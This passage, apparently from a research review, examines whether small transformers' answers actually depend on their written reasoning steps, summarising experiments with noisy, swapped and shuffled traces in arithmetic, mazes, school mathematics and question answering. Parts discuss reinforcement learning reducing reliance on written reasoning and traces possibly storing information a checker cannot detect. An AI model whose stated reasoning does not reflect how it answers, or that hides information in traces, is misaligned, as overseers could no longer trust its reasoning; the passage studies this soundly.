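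Written carries might provide the same information from the start. If so, models trained on correct carries and random digit sums should learn considerably faster than models trained with both randomized. This would be easier to check by plotting accuracy separately for each digit of the answer, as Zhao and colleagues do. Random carries should mostly delay learning of the leading digit, while random digit sums should mostly delay the other three. Lee and colleagues count an answer as right only if every digit is right, which hides such differences. Under that measure, a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of four digits right scores about 66%.

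The network learned the highest digits first, so a scratchpad can speed up learning sixtyfold without making the network learn addition the way people teach it. The network may still use the scratchpad, because it need not compute the digits in the order it learned them. In the longer format, it could take the leading 2 of 2219 almost directly from the 21 in its trace, which would also make that digit easy to learn first. Neither format writes out the carries between columns, so a model trained on Lee and colleagues' simplified scratchpad, which does, might learn the digits in a different order.

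## Varying the noise and testing what the answer follows

For each kind of label, Lee and colleagues randomized all or none, and they did not edit the steps their trained models wrote. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, varied the amount of noise. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model on worked additions, and it still added perfectly when 70% of the digits in its training traces were corrupted. But they measured only accuracy, not whether the answers followed the written steps.

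Wang and colleagues combined the two methods by training small transformers at many noise levels and then changing the written step to see whether the answer changed with it.

### The task and the two kinds of noise

Each example has the form

a × b − c → d − c → o

in arithmetic modulo 97. The question *e*₁ is a × b − c. The written step *e*₂ replaces the product with its value, d, and the answer *e*₃ is the number o. Wang and colleagues draw a, b and c uniformly from 0 to 96. Each number is a single token, so an example has 11 tokens and an end marker.

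The model has three layers, each with two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions. Its listed dimensions imply about 600,000 parameters, compared with 10.6 million for NanoGPT. Wang and colleagues trained it on 2 million examples for 62,500 weight updates. They computed the loss only from the first arrow onward, so the model didn't have to predict the question.

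They add noise after generating a correct example. With probability ε₁ they replace numbers in the question with random ones, and with probability ε₂ they independently do the same to the written step. They never change the answer. One correct example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, since 18 − 19 is −1, or 96 modulo 97. Noise in the step might turn it into 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96, which has a wrong step and a correct answer, like the examples in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Noise in the question might produce 2 × 40 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where the answer is wrong for the question but still agrees with the step.

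Lee and colleagues did not use the second kind of noise. Wang and colleagues use it to control how reliable both the question and the step are.

### Two measures of what the answer follows

Let f(*e*₁) be the answer computed from the question and f₂(*e*₂) the answer computed from the written step. A stepwise model's most probable answer is always f₂(*e*₂), and a skip-step model's is always f(*e*₁). Replacing the 18 in 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 with 50 makes a stepwise model answer 50 − 19 = 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

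The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of test questions on which such an edit leaves the answer unchanged. If the model writes the step *e*₂′ and the experimenter changes it to *ẽ*₂, then over *n* questions

INR = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[top answer given *e*₁ and *e*₂′ = top answer given *e*₁ and *ẽ*₂],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A stepwise model has an INR near 0 and a skip-step model has an INR near 1.

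The reasoning inconsistency ratio (RIR₁) requires no edits. It looks at the traces in which the model itself wrote a wrong step, and gives the share that nevertheless end in the right answer:

RIR₁ = (traces with a wrong step and a right answer) / (traces with a wrong step).

If a model wrote 50 − 19 for the example question, answering 96 would raise this ratio and answering 31 would lower it.

RIR₁ covers only the questions on which the model got the step wrong, and these may be unusual. INR falls by the same amount whenever the answer changes, whether the edit disrupts the model or leads it to answer 31. Wang and colleagues therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities are from those of a perfect stepwise model and a perfect skip-step model. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

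### The noise threshold

Without any noise, the trained model had an INR of 0, so changing the step always changed the answer. This happened even though answering without using the step would have fitted the data equally well.

One possible reason is that the step is closer to the answer than the question is. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on examples in the order d − c → a × b − c → o. Changing d − c still changed the answer every time, even though d − c now came first. The model relied on the simpler expression in both orders.

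They then set ε₁ to 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and varied ε₂ between 0 and 0.7. At each level of noise in the question, answers still partly followed the step while ε₂ was low. Once ε₂ passed a threshold, INR rose sharply and the answers stopped following the step. The same happened in arithmetic modulo 83. In *emergent reasoning*, an account of the work, co-author Zhong (2026) adds that stepwise answering persists when ε₂ is slightly larger than ε₁.

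The threshold can therefore be low. With ε₁ at 0.01, corrupting one step in ten was enough for the model to end up answering from the question.

Whether a model uses its written steps also depends on how long it is trained. In other runs, Wang and colleagues fixed ε₁ at 0.1, varied ε₂ from 0.001 to 0.9 and tested the models at many points during training. More training generally moved them towards skip-step answering. The boundaries were irregular. Three training sets drawn from the same distribution with different random seeds led to different switching times and sometimes to a different final rule. A threshold measured after 62,500 training steps might therefore be lower after a longer run.

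### The odds when question and step disagree

A short calculation, which is not taken from the paper, shows why noisy steps favour the question. Suppose that the question and the step in a training example lead to different answers. Leaving aside coincidences, at least one of them must be corrupted. The probability that only the step is corrupted is (1 − ε₁)ε₂, and the probability that only the question is corrupted is ε₁(1 − ε₂). The odds that the question gives the right answer and the step does not are therefore

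(1 − ε₁)ε₂ : ε₁(1 − ε₂).

For ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.099 to 0.009, or 11 to 1, so a model that answers from the question in such cases will be right far more often than one that answers from the step.

The odds are even when ε₁ = ε₂ and favour the question beyond that point. The model still answers stepwise slightly past it, so the threshold can't depend on the odds alone, and something else must be making the model use the step.

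The benefit of switching is also small just above that point. A model that always follows the step is right with probability 1 − ε₂, and one that always follows the question is right with probability 1 − ε₁, so switching from the step to the question raises accuracy by ε₂ − ε₁. With ε₁ at 0.01, that is nine percentage points when ε₂ is 0.1, but only one point when ε₂ is 0.02.

### From stepwise to skip-step in a single run

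Wang and colleagues followed one model through training with ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1. Within the first 1,000 training steps, it learned to put the operators and arrows in the right places. It then went through three phases.

In the *stepwise* phase, the answer depended mostly on the written step. Accuracy reached about 90%, as expected when a tenth of the steps are wrong.

In the *mixed* phase that followed, the model gave the common answer when the question and the step agreed, and spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they disagreed. Accuracy stayed at about 90%, but the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, rose temporarily. An even spread over all 97 numbers would give the maximum entropy, ln 97 ≈ 4.57 nats.

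In the *skip-step* phase, the answer depended mostly on the question. Accuracy rose to about 99% and entropy fell again.

The training loss fell throughout, even while accuracy stayed flat and entropy rose. We can see how this is possible from the two noise rates alone. The table gives the accuracy of each way of answering and the lowest average loss it allows on the answer. These figures are also calculated from the noise rates, not taken from the paper.

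| Way of answering | Prediction when question and step disagree | Accuracy | Lowest loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Mostly the step's answer | 90% | 0.78 |
| Mixed | All 97 numbers equally likely | 89% | 0.50 |
| Skip-step | Mostly the question's answer | 99% | 0.10 |
| Best use of both | 91% on the question's answer, 8% on the step's | 99% | 0.04 |

A stepwise model has no way to detect which steps are wrong, so it has to leave some probability for a mistake in every example. A mixed model can put all its probability on one answer when the question and the step agree, and has the full loss of 4.57 nats only in the 10.9% of examples where they don't. Its average loss is therefore lower, although it gives no more correct answers.

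To behave this way, the network must be able to detect that 50 is not 2 × 9. It also needs this product to write the step, so learning to write steps may have given it part of what it later uses to skip them.

Wang and colleagues also compared the largest activation in the model's last layer at the answer position for consistent and inconsistent examples. The difference grew quickly in the mixed phase and shrank when the model moved to skip-step answering. They see this as an early form of self-verification. But the measurement adds little to what the model's answers already show, because a model whose answers are certain for consistent examples and uncertain for inconsistent ones must represent the two differently somewhere.

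INR cannot separate the first two phases, since an edit usually changes the top answer in both. It also scores a model that makes the best use of both sources as completely skip-step, because it counts only the most probable answer. By the end of the run, the model's probabilities were close to the best possible ones, which still assign about 8% to the step's answer when the two sources disagree. The model may therefore have kept a slight dependence on the step that INR does not detect.

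Other noise rates led to different final phases. With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, the model kept answering stepwise, as the odds would predict. With both at 0.1, it was still in the mixed phase after 62,500 training steps. Wang and colleagues suggest in one place that this phase gives the lowest loss when the noise rates are equal, and in another that the model is stuck at a poor solution. The second explanation fits better. When the two candidate answers disagree at these rates, the best prediction gives each about 47%, which has a much lower loss than spreading the probability over 97 numbers. Their measurements show that the model had not reached this prediction.

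Testing only the finished model would have missed the stepwise phase. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, found a similar development in models that carry out their intermediate steps in internal states instead of written text. Accuracy could improve while the models became less responsive to edits that changed the correct answer. This change progressed differently under different training methods.

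### Why the less reliable rule comes first

The model learned a rule that is right 90% of the time before it learned one that is right 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones.

Stepwise answering takes one subtraction, which has 97² = 9,409 possible inputs. Skip-step answering combines a multiplication with a subtraction, with 97³ = 912,673 possible questions. In 2 million examples, each subtraction occurs about 200 times on average and each question only about twice.

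Until the network can work out the answer from the question, it can improve only by following the step. Following the step already works well on nine examples in ten, so most of the training signal for the harder rule comes from the remaining tenth. The network needs many updates to learn the multiplication and subtraction from that signal, which delays the switch. Noiseless data contain no examples in which the step fails, so they provide little training signal for switching.

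Other experiments support the idea that transformers learn in this order. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained transformers on ordinary text. The models stopped improving on patterns that involve few tokens at a time while they were still learning patterns that involve many.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) distinguishes how often a feature of the input predicts the right label from how easily a network can learn that feature. In Wang and colleagues' task, the question predicts the answer better than the step does, but the step is easier to learn from. Paren's features were parities, which depend on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. Transformers tolerated noise in these features well but had difficulty learning the complex ones, even when those were highly predictive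 and training data were plentiful.

Simplicity bias can also stop a transformer from learning the right rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped random input bits in the training examples but left the labels correct. For many randomly chosen functions, the trained transformers did almost as well as possible on noisy inputs but failed on clean ones. Peters and colleagues explain that with noisy inputs, the best predictor is often a simpler function than the true one, and transformers tend to learn that function instead.

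Wang and colleagues tested the role of simplicity more directly by making the question harder. They used questions of the form (a + b) × c − d, modulo 29, with a written step that still left a single subtraction. With ε₁ at 0.01, it took more noise in the step to make these models switch to skip-step answering. The odds depend only on the two noise rates, so they can't explain the difference. The experiment does not show whether a harder question prevents the switch or only delays it.

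Transformers also replace one working strategy with another in other tasks. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes models that could solve a task using either examples in the prompt or information stored in their weights. They first used the examples and later stopped, while the training loss kept falling. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the strategy that eventually wins can help the earlier one form. Something like the reverse may happen in Wang and colleagues' task, if learning to write the product helps the model do without the written step.

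### What the threshold implies for random labels

In Lee and colleagues' addition experiment, the question is never corrupted (ε₁ = 0), so when the question and the steps disagree, the steps are wrong. Given enough training, even a small share of wrong steps should lead the model to answer from the question, although if very few steps are wrong, the switch might take longer than any practical training run.

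Fully random digit sums and carries correspond to ε₂ = 1, far beyond any threshold in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They should also change how training proceeds. A model trained on steps with 10% noise can first learn an easy rule that is usually right, but no such rule exists when every step is random. The model then has to learn from the start to add the numbers in the question, which fits the fact that its learning curve rises later.

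Lee and colleagues' correct labels correspond to training without noise, where Wang and colleagues found that models answered step by step. Copying digit sums is even simpler than subtraction, which is further reason to think that NanoGPT copied them when they were correct. It should also have copied them when only the carries were random.

These are predictions from a different task. One could test them by corrupting 1%, 10% or 50% of the digit sums in training and then changing a digit sum in the trained model's scratchpad.

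### Longer traces, larger models and reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' traces have only one intermediate step, so skipping it takes one extra internal operation. In a trace with 20 steps, skipping them all might require more computation than the network can do before it answers. Noisy steps would then lower its accuracy, and it would have no better rule to switch to. The task also has so few possible questions that two million random examples include most of them, so the skip-step models may have partly memorized answers instead of calculating them.

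Zhong suggests that training on traces with little noise may make language models reason from their steps, but has tested this only on the artificial task.

Network size also affects the result. When Wang and colleagues used five layers instead of three, INR fell and then returned to 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, and the temporary rise in entropy disappeared. All the phases became visible again when they made the task harder by using arithmetic modulo 113. A network with spare capacity seems to stop answering step by step sooner. Xin found that larger language models follow edited steps more than smaller ones do, but did not train them on the task, so did not test how size affects learning from noisy steps.

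Wang and colleagues' models all learned by predicting the next token in fixed examples. Many current models also undergo reinforcement learning, in which they write their own traces and receive a reward for correct answers, whether or not the answers depend on the traces. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks. On 19 of them, cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answers less as training progressed. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning can also restore accuracy on school mathematics problems after training on corrupted traces. However, accuracy alone does not show which rule the model has learned.

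Noise in the question may have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried four ways of discouraging models from answering directly from the prompt. One disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during weight updates. This makes the prompt a less reliable source for the answer, much as a higher ε₁ does. The interventions generally made answers depend more on the written reasoning across arithmetic, code repair and mathematics problems.

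## Training on traces that are swapped, shuffled or wrong

Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used tasks simple enough for a small network to solve without written steps. Tasks that need long chains of operations are a harder test. Three studies, all co-authored by Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, corrupted the traces but kept the final answers correct, either for such tasks or for answering questions about a text.

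### Search traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The model receives the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and answers with a plan, which is a list of moves. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal without entering a wall, even if a shorter one exists.

The trace is a log of A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The algorithm keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the moves remaining (the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal). It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. Each line of the log gives the operation ("create" or "close"),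 the cell's coordinates, the number of moves from the start and the estimate. The search also explores dead ends, so a log can run to thousands of tokens.

A program can check such a trace by replaying it. Valmeekam and colleagues call a trace valid only if every operation is legal, the search closes the goal and the plan matches the path it found.

They made swapped traces by shuffling the logs among the problems. Each maze kept its correct plan but was paired with the log of a search through a different maze, with other walls and another start and goal. A swapped trace therefore has the right form but contains no information about the maze in the question.

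The models used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They were trained from random weights on 500,000 mazes. One set of models was trained on mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and another on grids with randomly scattered walls. The second type of maze comes from *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers to imitate this kind of search. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 new mazes of each type. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops, while the drunkard's walk produces caves with open rooms.

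| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

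On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained on correct traces, but with only one training run of each, this difference is too small to show that swapped traces are better. Both models scored about 70 points higher than the one trained on plans alone. The swapped model's gain can't come from reading a search of the maze it was solving, because none of its traces were valid. Most either closed a cell that was not on the open list, typically because the log began at a start cell from another maze, or entered a wall.

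The swapped model also did better on some unfamiliar mazes. After training on random walls, it scored higher on all five maze types, and by 33 points on the two with open spaces. It also did better when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training with different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9% on random walls) and when they shuffled the traces differently (86.4%). They report no plans-only model for random walls, so it is unknown how much either kind of trace helped there.

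Models trained on correct traces may do worse on these mazes because correct traces are harder to write. Such a model has to produce thousands of tokens that fit the maze before it can give its plan, whereas a model trained on swapped traces can write any plausible log. Across the five types of test maze, about a third of the outputs from the correct-trace models contained a malformed line, compared with 10.1% and 4.5% for the two swapped-trace models. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on correct Wilson traces on 100 grids with no walls. It solved only five, and on some it wrote up to the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid plan. If this explanation is right, the correct-trace model may do worse because it depends on its trace.

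Valmeekam and colleagues did not edit their trained models' traces, so they did not directly test how much the plan depends on the trace. Their error counts suggest that the dependence may be incomplete. In 8.2% of the outputs from the model trained on correct Wilson traces, the search was legal throughout but led to a different plan from the one the model gave.

### Partial swapping and reinforcement learning

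Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It recovered only when nearly all the traces were swapped, eventually matching or exceeding the accuracy with correct traces.

They conclude that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. A mixed training set may also be harder because the model has to learn two rules. It can take the plan from the trace when the trace belongs to the maze, but otherwise it has to find the path in the maze itself. With half the traces swapped, only 25,000 examples reward the first rule, and the model has to learn the second mostly from the other 25,000. A larger training set might make the dip smaller, but they varied the proportion of swapped traces at only one training set size.

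They then further trained the models that had learned from 500,000 mazes, using reinforcement learning. Their method, GRPO, has a model write several attempts at each problem (here 16) and makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable. The table shows the results on the type of maze each model was trained on. Validity is the share of correct plans that came with a valid trace.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Validity before | Validity after |
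|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but in the third model validity fell by almost half. This fits the finding of Yu and colleagues that answers can become less dependent on written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it isn't proof, because an invalid trace can still be useful. The third model became much more likely to close a cell that was not on the open list, and a log with such a gap may still contain the whole path to the goal.

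Reinforcement learning also makes the swapped models harder to interpret. In their original training, the trace had no connection to the maze, so nothing encouraged the model to put useful information in it. Reinforcement learning rewards correct plans, which favours any trace that makes the plan easier to find, including one that stores information in a form the checker can't detect. Testing whether this happened would require changing the traces and seeing whether the plans change.

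### School mathematics with up to 23 operations

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics problems in which the number of steps is easier to control. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees. The problem also includes an irrelevant sentence about walruses. The question is how many organs each marsh contains.

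All arithmetic is modulo 23. The correct trace defines one quantity per sentence: 18 ilea, 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, 21 salivary glands, 18 + 21 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. This problem takes five operations. A checker tests whether each step uses the quantities it should and gets the arithmetic right.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Each model saw about 51 million problems, newly generated throughout training. Puduppully and colleagues compared correct ("clean") traces, traces from other problems, partly shuffled traces and no traces. To make the partly shuffled traces, they took a share of the sentences from the beginning and shuffled all their tokens together, leaving the later sentences intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, whether or not the trace was valid.

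| Operations | Clean | First 30% shuffled | Swapped | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15, mixed | 100.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 74.9 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 27.8 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero turns every product that depends on it into zero. The swapped and no-trace models are therefore close to guessing on the longest problems.

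The swapped model's traces always belong to another problem, yet it scores 81.7% on the mixed test because nearly half of the problems have four operations or fewer, and almost any of these models can solve those directly. Its accuracy drops steeply on longer problems, and from five operations upwards it is below that of the model that writes no trace. The gap is largest at ten operations, where the swapped model scores 36.6% and the model without a trace scores 58.2%.

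A model can do without useful steps only when its network can carry out the operations internally. Beyond about seven operations, it is increasingly unable to do this, and correct steps make a large difference. Lee and colleagues' three-digit additions are probably below this limit.

Shuffling lowered accuracy much less than swapping did. With the first 10% of sentences shuffled, accuracy stayed within about two points of the clean model at every level. With 30% shuffled, none of the model's traces passed the checker, but it still scored 74.9% at 15 operations, three times the score without a trace. In one trace, the first readable sentence sets a quantity T equal to B, with the value 13, but B could only have been defined in the shuffled block.

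This probably works because the shuffled sentences come first and contain the early steps. In a problem with 15 operations, 30% is four or five operations, and the no-trace model gets at least 98% of problems that short right. A model can therefore work out the early values internally and then calculate the rest in writing. The shuffled block also still contains the names and numbers of the early steps, which may help. Shuffling the last sentences would be a stronger test, but Puduppully and colleagues always started from the front.

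Heavier shuffling removed the benefit. Accuracy at 15 operations was 42.9% with half of the sentences shuffled and 0.6% with three quarters shuffled. Because 0.6% is lower than guessing, the loss of useful steps can't be the only cause. Puduppully and colleagues report that on problems longer than those in training, the models trained with at least 75% of sentences shuffled mostly never finished their output. This failure may have already started at 15 operations.

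### Correct answers with invalid traces

The clean model learned only from valid traces, and on problems like those in training its correct answers almost always came with valid traces. On harder problems, the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar pattern in mazes. They trained a model on 50,000 correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in this range, its accuracy was 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct plans came with a valid trace. When the correct search took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2% and the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell to 51.8%.

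A breakdown of the iGSM errors suggests that the models could have got many of these answers by using their traces. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 234 of them, the first error was a step that used the wrong quantity but still produced the right value. In one case from the clean model, the trace adds 7 to the number of an owl's cells when it should have used the number of its organs, but both are 0. In another 119, the trace contained a wrong value but later multiplied it by zero. A model that calculated its answer strictly from the written numbers would also have been right in all 353 cases.

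Another 352 traces did not parse, for instance because they used an undefined symbol. The many zeros in the task may also partly explain some of these answers. Validity is a property of the trace's text, so it does not by itself show how the model produced the answer.

Validity is still a good indicator of whether the answer is right. At 23 operations, the clean model's answer was correct in 94% of cases with a valid trace and 32% of cases with an invalid one. Some valid traces have wrong answers partly because the checker verifies which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them. One valid trace multiplied the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile, and the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard.

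Someone reading a trace without seeing the problem would miss many of the errors. Just over half of the 750 invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and were wrong only because they did not match the problem.

### Wrong facts in question answering

The third study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), starts with models already trained on ordinary text and fine-tunes them to answer questions about a given passage. Each trace gives the category of the question and the fact needed to answer it. For example, one question asks where a man worked while also working for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the category "during" and quotes the sentence saying that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

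To make the incorrect traces, Bhambri and colleagues chose a wrong category and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. They used three sets of questions: CoTemp (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (short artificial stories). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
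| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Models trained on incorrect traces scored higher than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lower in four. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that correct traces improve answers. But training on correct traces beat training on answers alone by more than a point in only one case, Qwen on MARCO, where the answer-only model scored 3.4%. This limits what the comparison can show about corruption, because wrong steps can't remove a benefit that correct steps didn't provide.

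The two-part format may contain too little to help. Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. These traces gave the highest accuracy on CoTemp in all but one of the models they tried. The short correct traces gave the lowest accuracy, although participants in a 100-person study found them the easiest to follow.

The incorrect traces were also more informative than swapped ones, because a label that is always wrong rules out one possibility, which a random label does not. Even after training on wrong facts, the models often wrote the right one. On CoTemp, Bhambri and colleagues scored the fact as correct in 56.9% of Qwen's traces and 73.6% of those from the smaller Llama. The models could therefore have used the trace to answer more often than the researchers intended.

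Bhambri and colleagues tested whether correct traces and correct answers tended to occur together in the two smaller models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant association and conclude that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. The test can't establish independence, because it could have missed a weak association. It also leaves out the models trained on correct traces, where one would expect a stronger link.

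### Why the maze and iGSM results differ

The maze and iGSM experiments both trained models from scratch on traces that a program can check, but training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% on mazes and lowered it from 87.6% to 81.7% on iGSM.

| | Wilson mazes | iGSM, up to 15 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 380 million | 124 million |
| Different training problems | 500,000 | about 51 million |
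| Passes through the data | about 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy without traces | 10.0% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy with correct traces | 79.9% | 100.0% |
| Accuracy with swapped traces | 83.3% | 81.7% |

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the tasks become difficult in different ways. An unfamiliar type of maze has a new structure but the same size, while a longer iGSM problem needs more operations in sequence, eventually more than the network can do internally. The fall in accuracy from five to 15 operations supports this account of iGSM. But the account doesn't explain why the model without traces does so badly on the mazes. The swapped model finds the path without help from any information about the maze in its trace, so the task can't require correct written steps.

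One could also check whether models trained on swapped traces fail on mazes that need a long search, as they do on long iGSM problems. Valmeekam and colleagues broke down accuracy by search length only for a model trained on correct traces.

A **weak baseline** explains more of the results. The plans-only model may score 10.0% because it learned too little from 500,000 examples, not because the task needs a trace. Lehnert and colleagues found that the performance of maze models trained without traces depended heavily on the amount of data. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, these models fell far behind those trained with traces, but with enough data they caught up with the weakest trace-trained models.

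The best evidence comes from another experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search logs written as English sentences.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
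| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

With the stronger baseline, the benefit of swapped traces disappears. On Wilson and depth-first mazes, models trained on swapped traces do slightly worse than those trained on plans alone, and on caves they do much worse. Only correct traces bring a large gain on depth-first mazes. This pattern looks more like the iGSM results than those from the smaller maze models. Valmeekam and colleagues caution that Qwen's earlier training may have included mazes, in which case it needed to learn only the answer format. Even so, a network can solve these mazes almost perfectly without producing a trace.

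The small model still learned something from swapped traces that it did not learn from plans. It started with 944 meaningless tokens and had to learn, for example, which coordinates are next to each other. A search log contains thousands of tokens about neighbouring cells and distances, and this information is correct whichever maze the log belongs to. Qwen3-8B had already learned how numbers work, and the iGSM models were trained on a hundred times as many problems, so both had less to gain from this information.

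This would be a benefit of learning from the steps without reading them, as with the explanations that Wadhwa and colleagues placed after the answer. It has not been tested for mazes, but one could put the swapped trace after the plan, or train a model first on search logs and then on plans alone. Training the 380-million-parameter model on many more mazes without traces would show how much of the gap is due to a lack of data.

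Matching trace length to problem difficulty does not explain either result well. In the maze models trained on correct traces, trace length had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the real search on Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on random walls. The model trained on swapped traces did equally well, although the length of its training traces had nothing to do with the maze. For iGSM, Puduppully and colleagues tested this directly by swapping traces only between problems with the same number of operations, so harder problems came with longer traces. Accuracy was 81.4%, practically the same as with random swaps.

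Longer traces can also lower accuracy. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained model Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K, a set of human-written school mathematics problems. They inserted steps from other problems into short correct solutions and kept the answers correct. Accuracy was 59.0% with no foreign steps, 50.1% with two, 41.3% with four and 23.0% with eight, compared with 14.9% without reasoning. The smaller 1B version scored 2.4% with eight foreign steps, lower than its 3.6% without reasoning. The traces still contained all the correct steps, but their average length had grown from 94 tokens to 879.

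In models that already reason well, extra length seems to neither help nor hurt much. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared longer and shorter solutions that 25 models wrote to the same questions with the same plan. The extra tokens left accuracy essentially unchanged in the independently trained reasoning models. Where longer solutions did better in other models, the gain was associated with content that checked the work.

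Extra computation could still explain part of the maze result. A swapped trace contains nothing about the maze being solved, but it puts thousands of positions between the question and the plan, and the network could use them to search for the path internally. The iGSM results are evidence against a general effect, since swapped traces add positions there too but lower accuracy. However, iGSM traces are much shorter than search logs, and finding a path may be easier to spread over many positions than a chain of sums in which each depends on the one before.

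The obvious control is a maze model trained with several thousand filler tokens in place of the log, which would give it the same number of positions but no practice with coordinates and distances. Neither Valmeekam and colleagues nor Puduppully and colleagues trained such a model. The weak baseline is therefore the best-supported explanation of the contrast, but how swapped traces helped the small maze model is still unknown.

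### Traces that end in wrong answers

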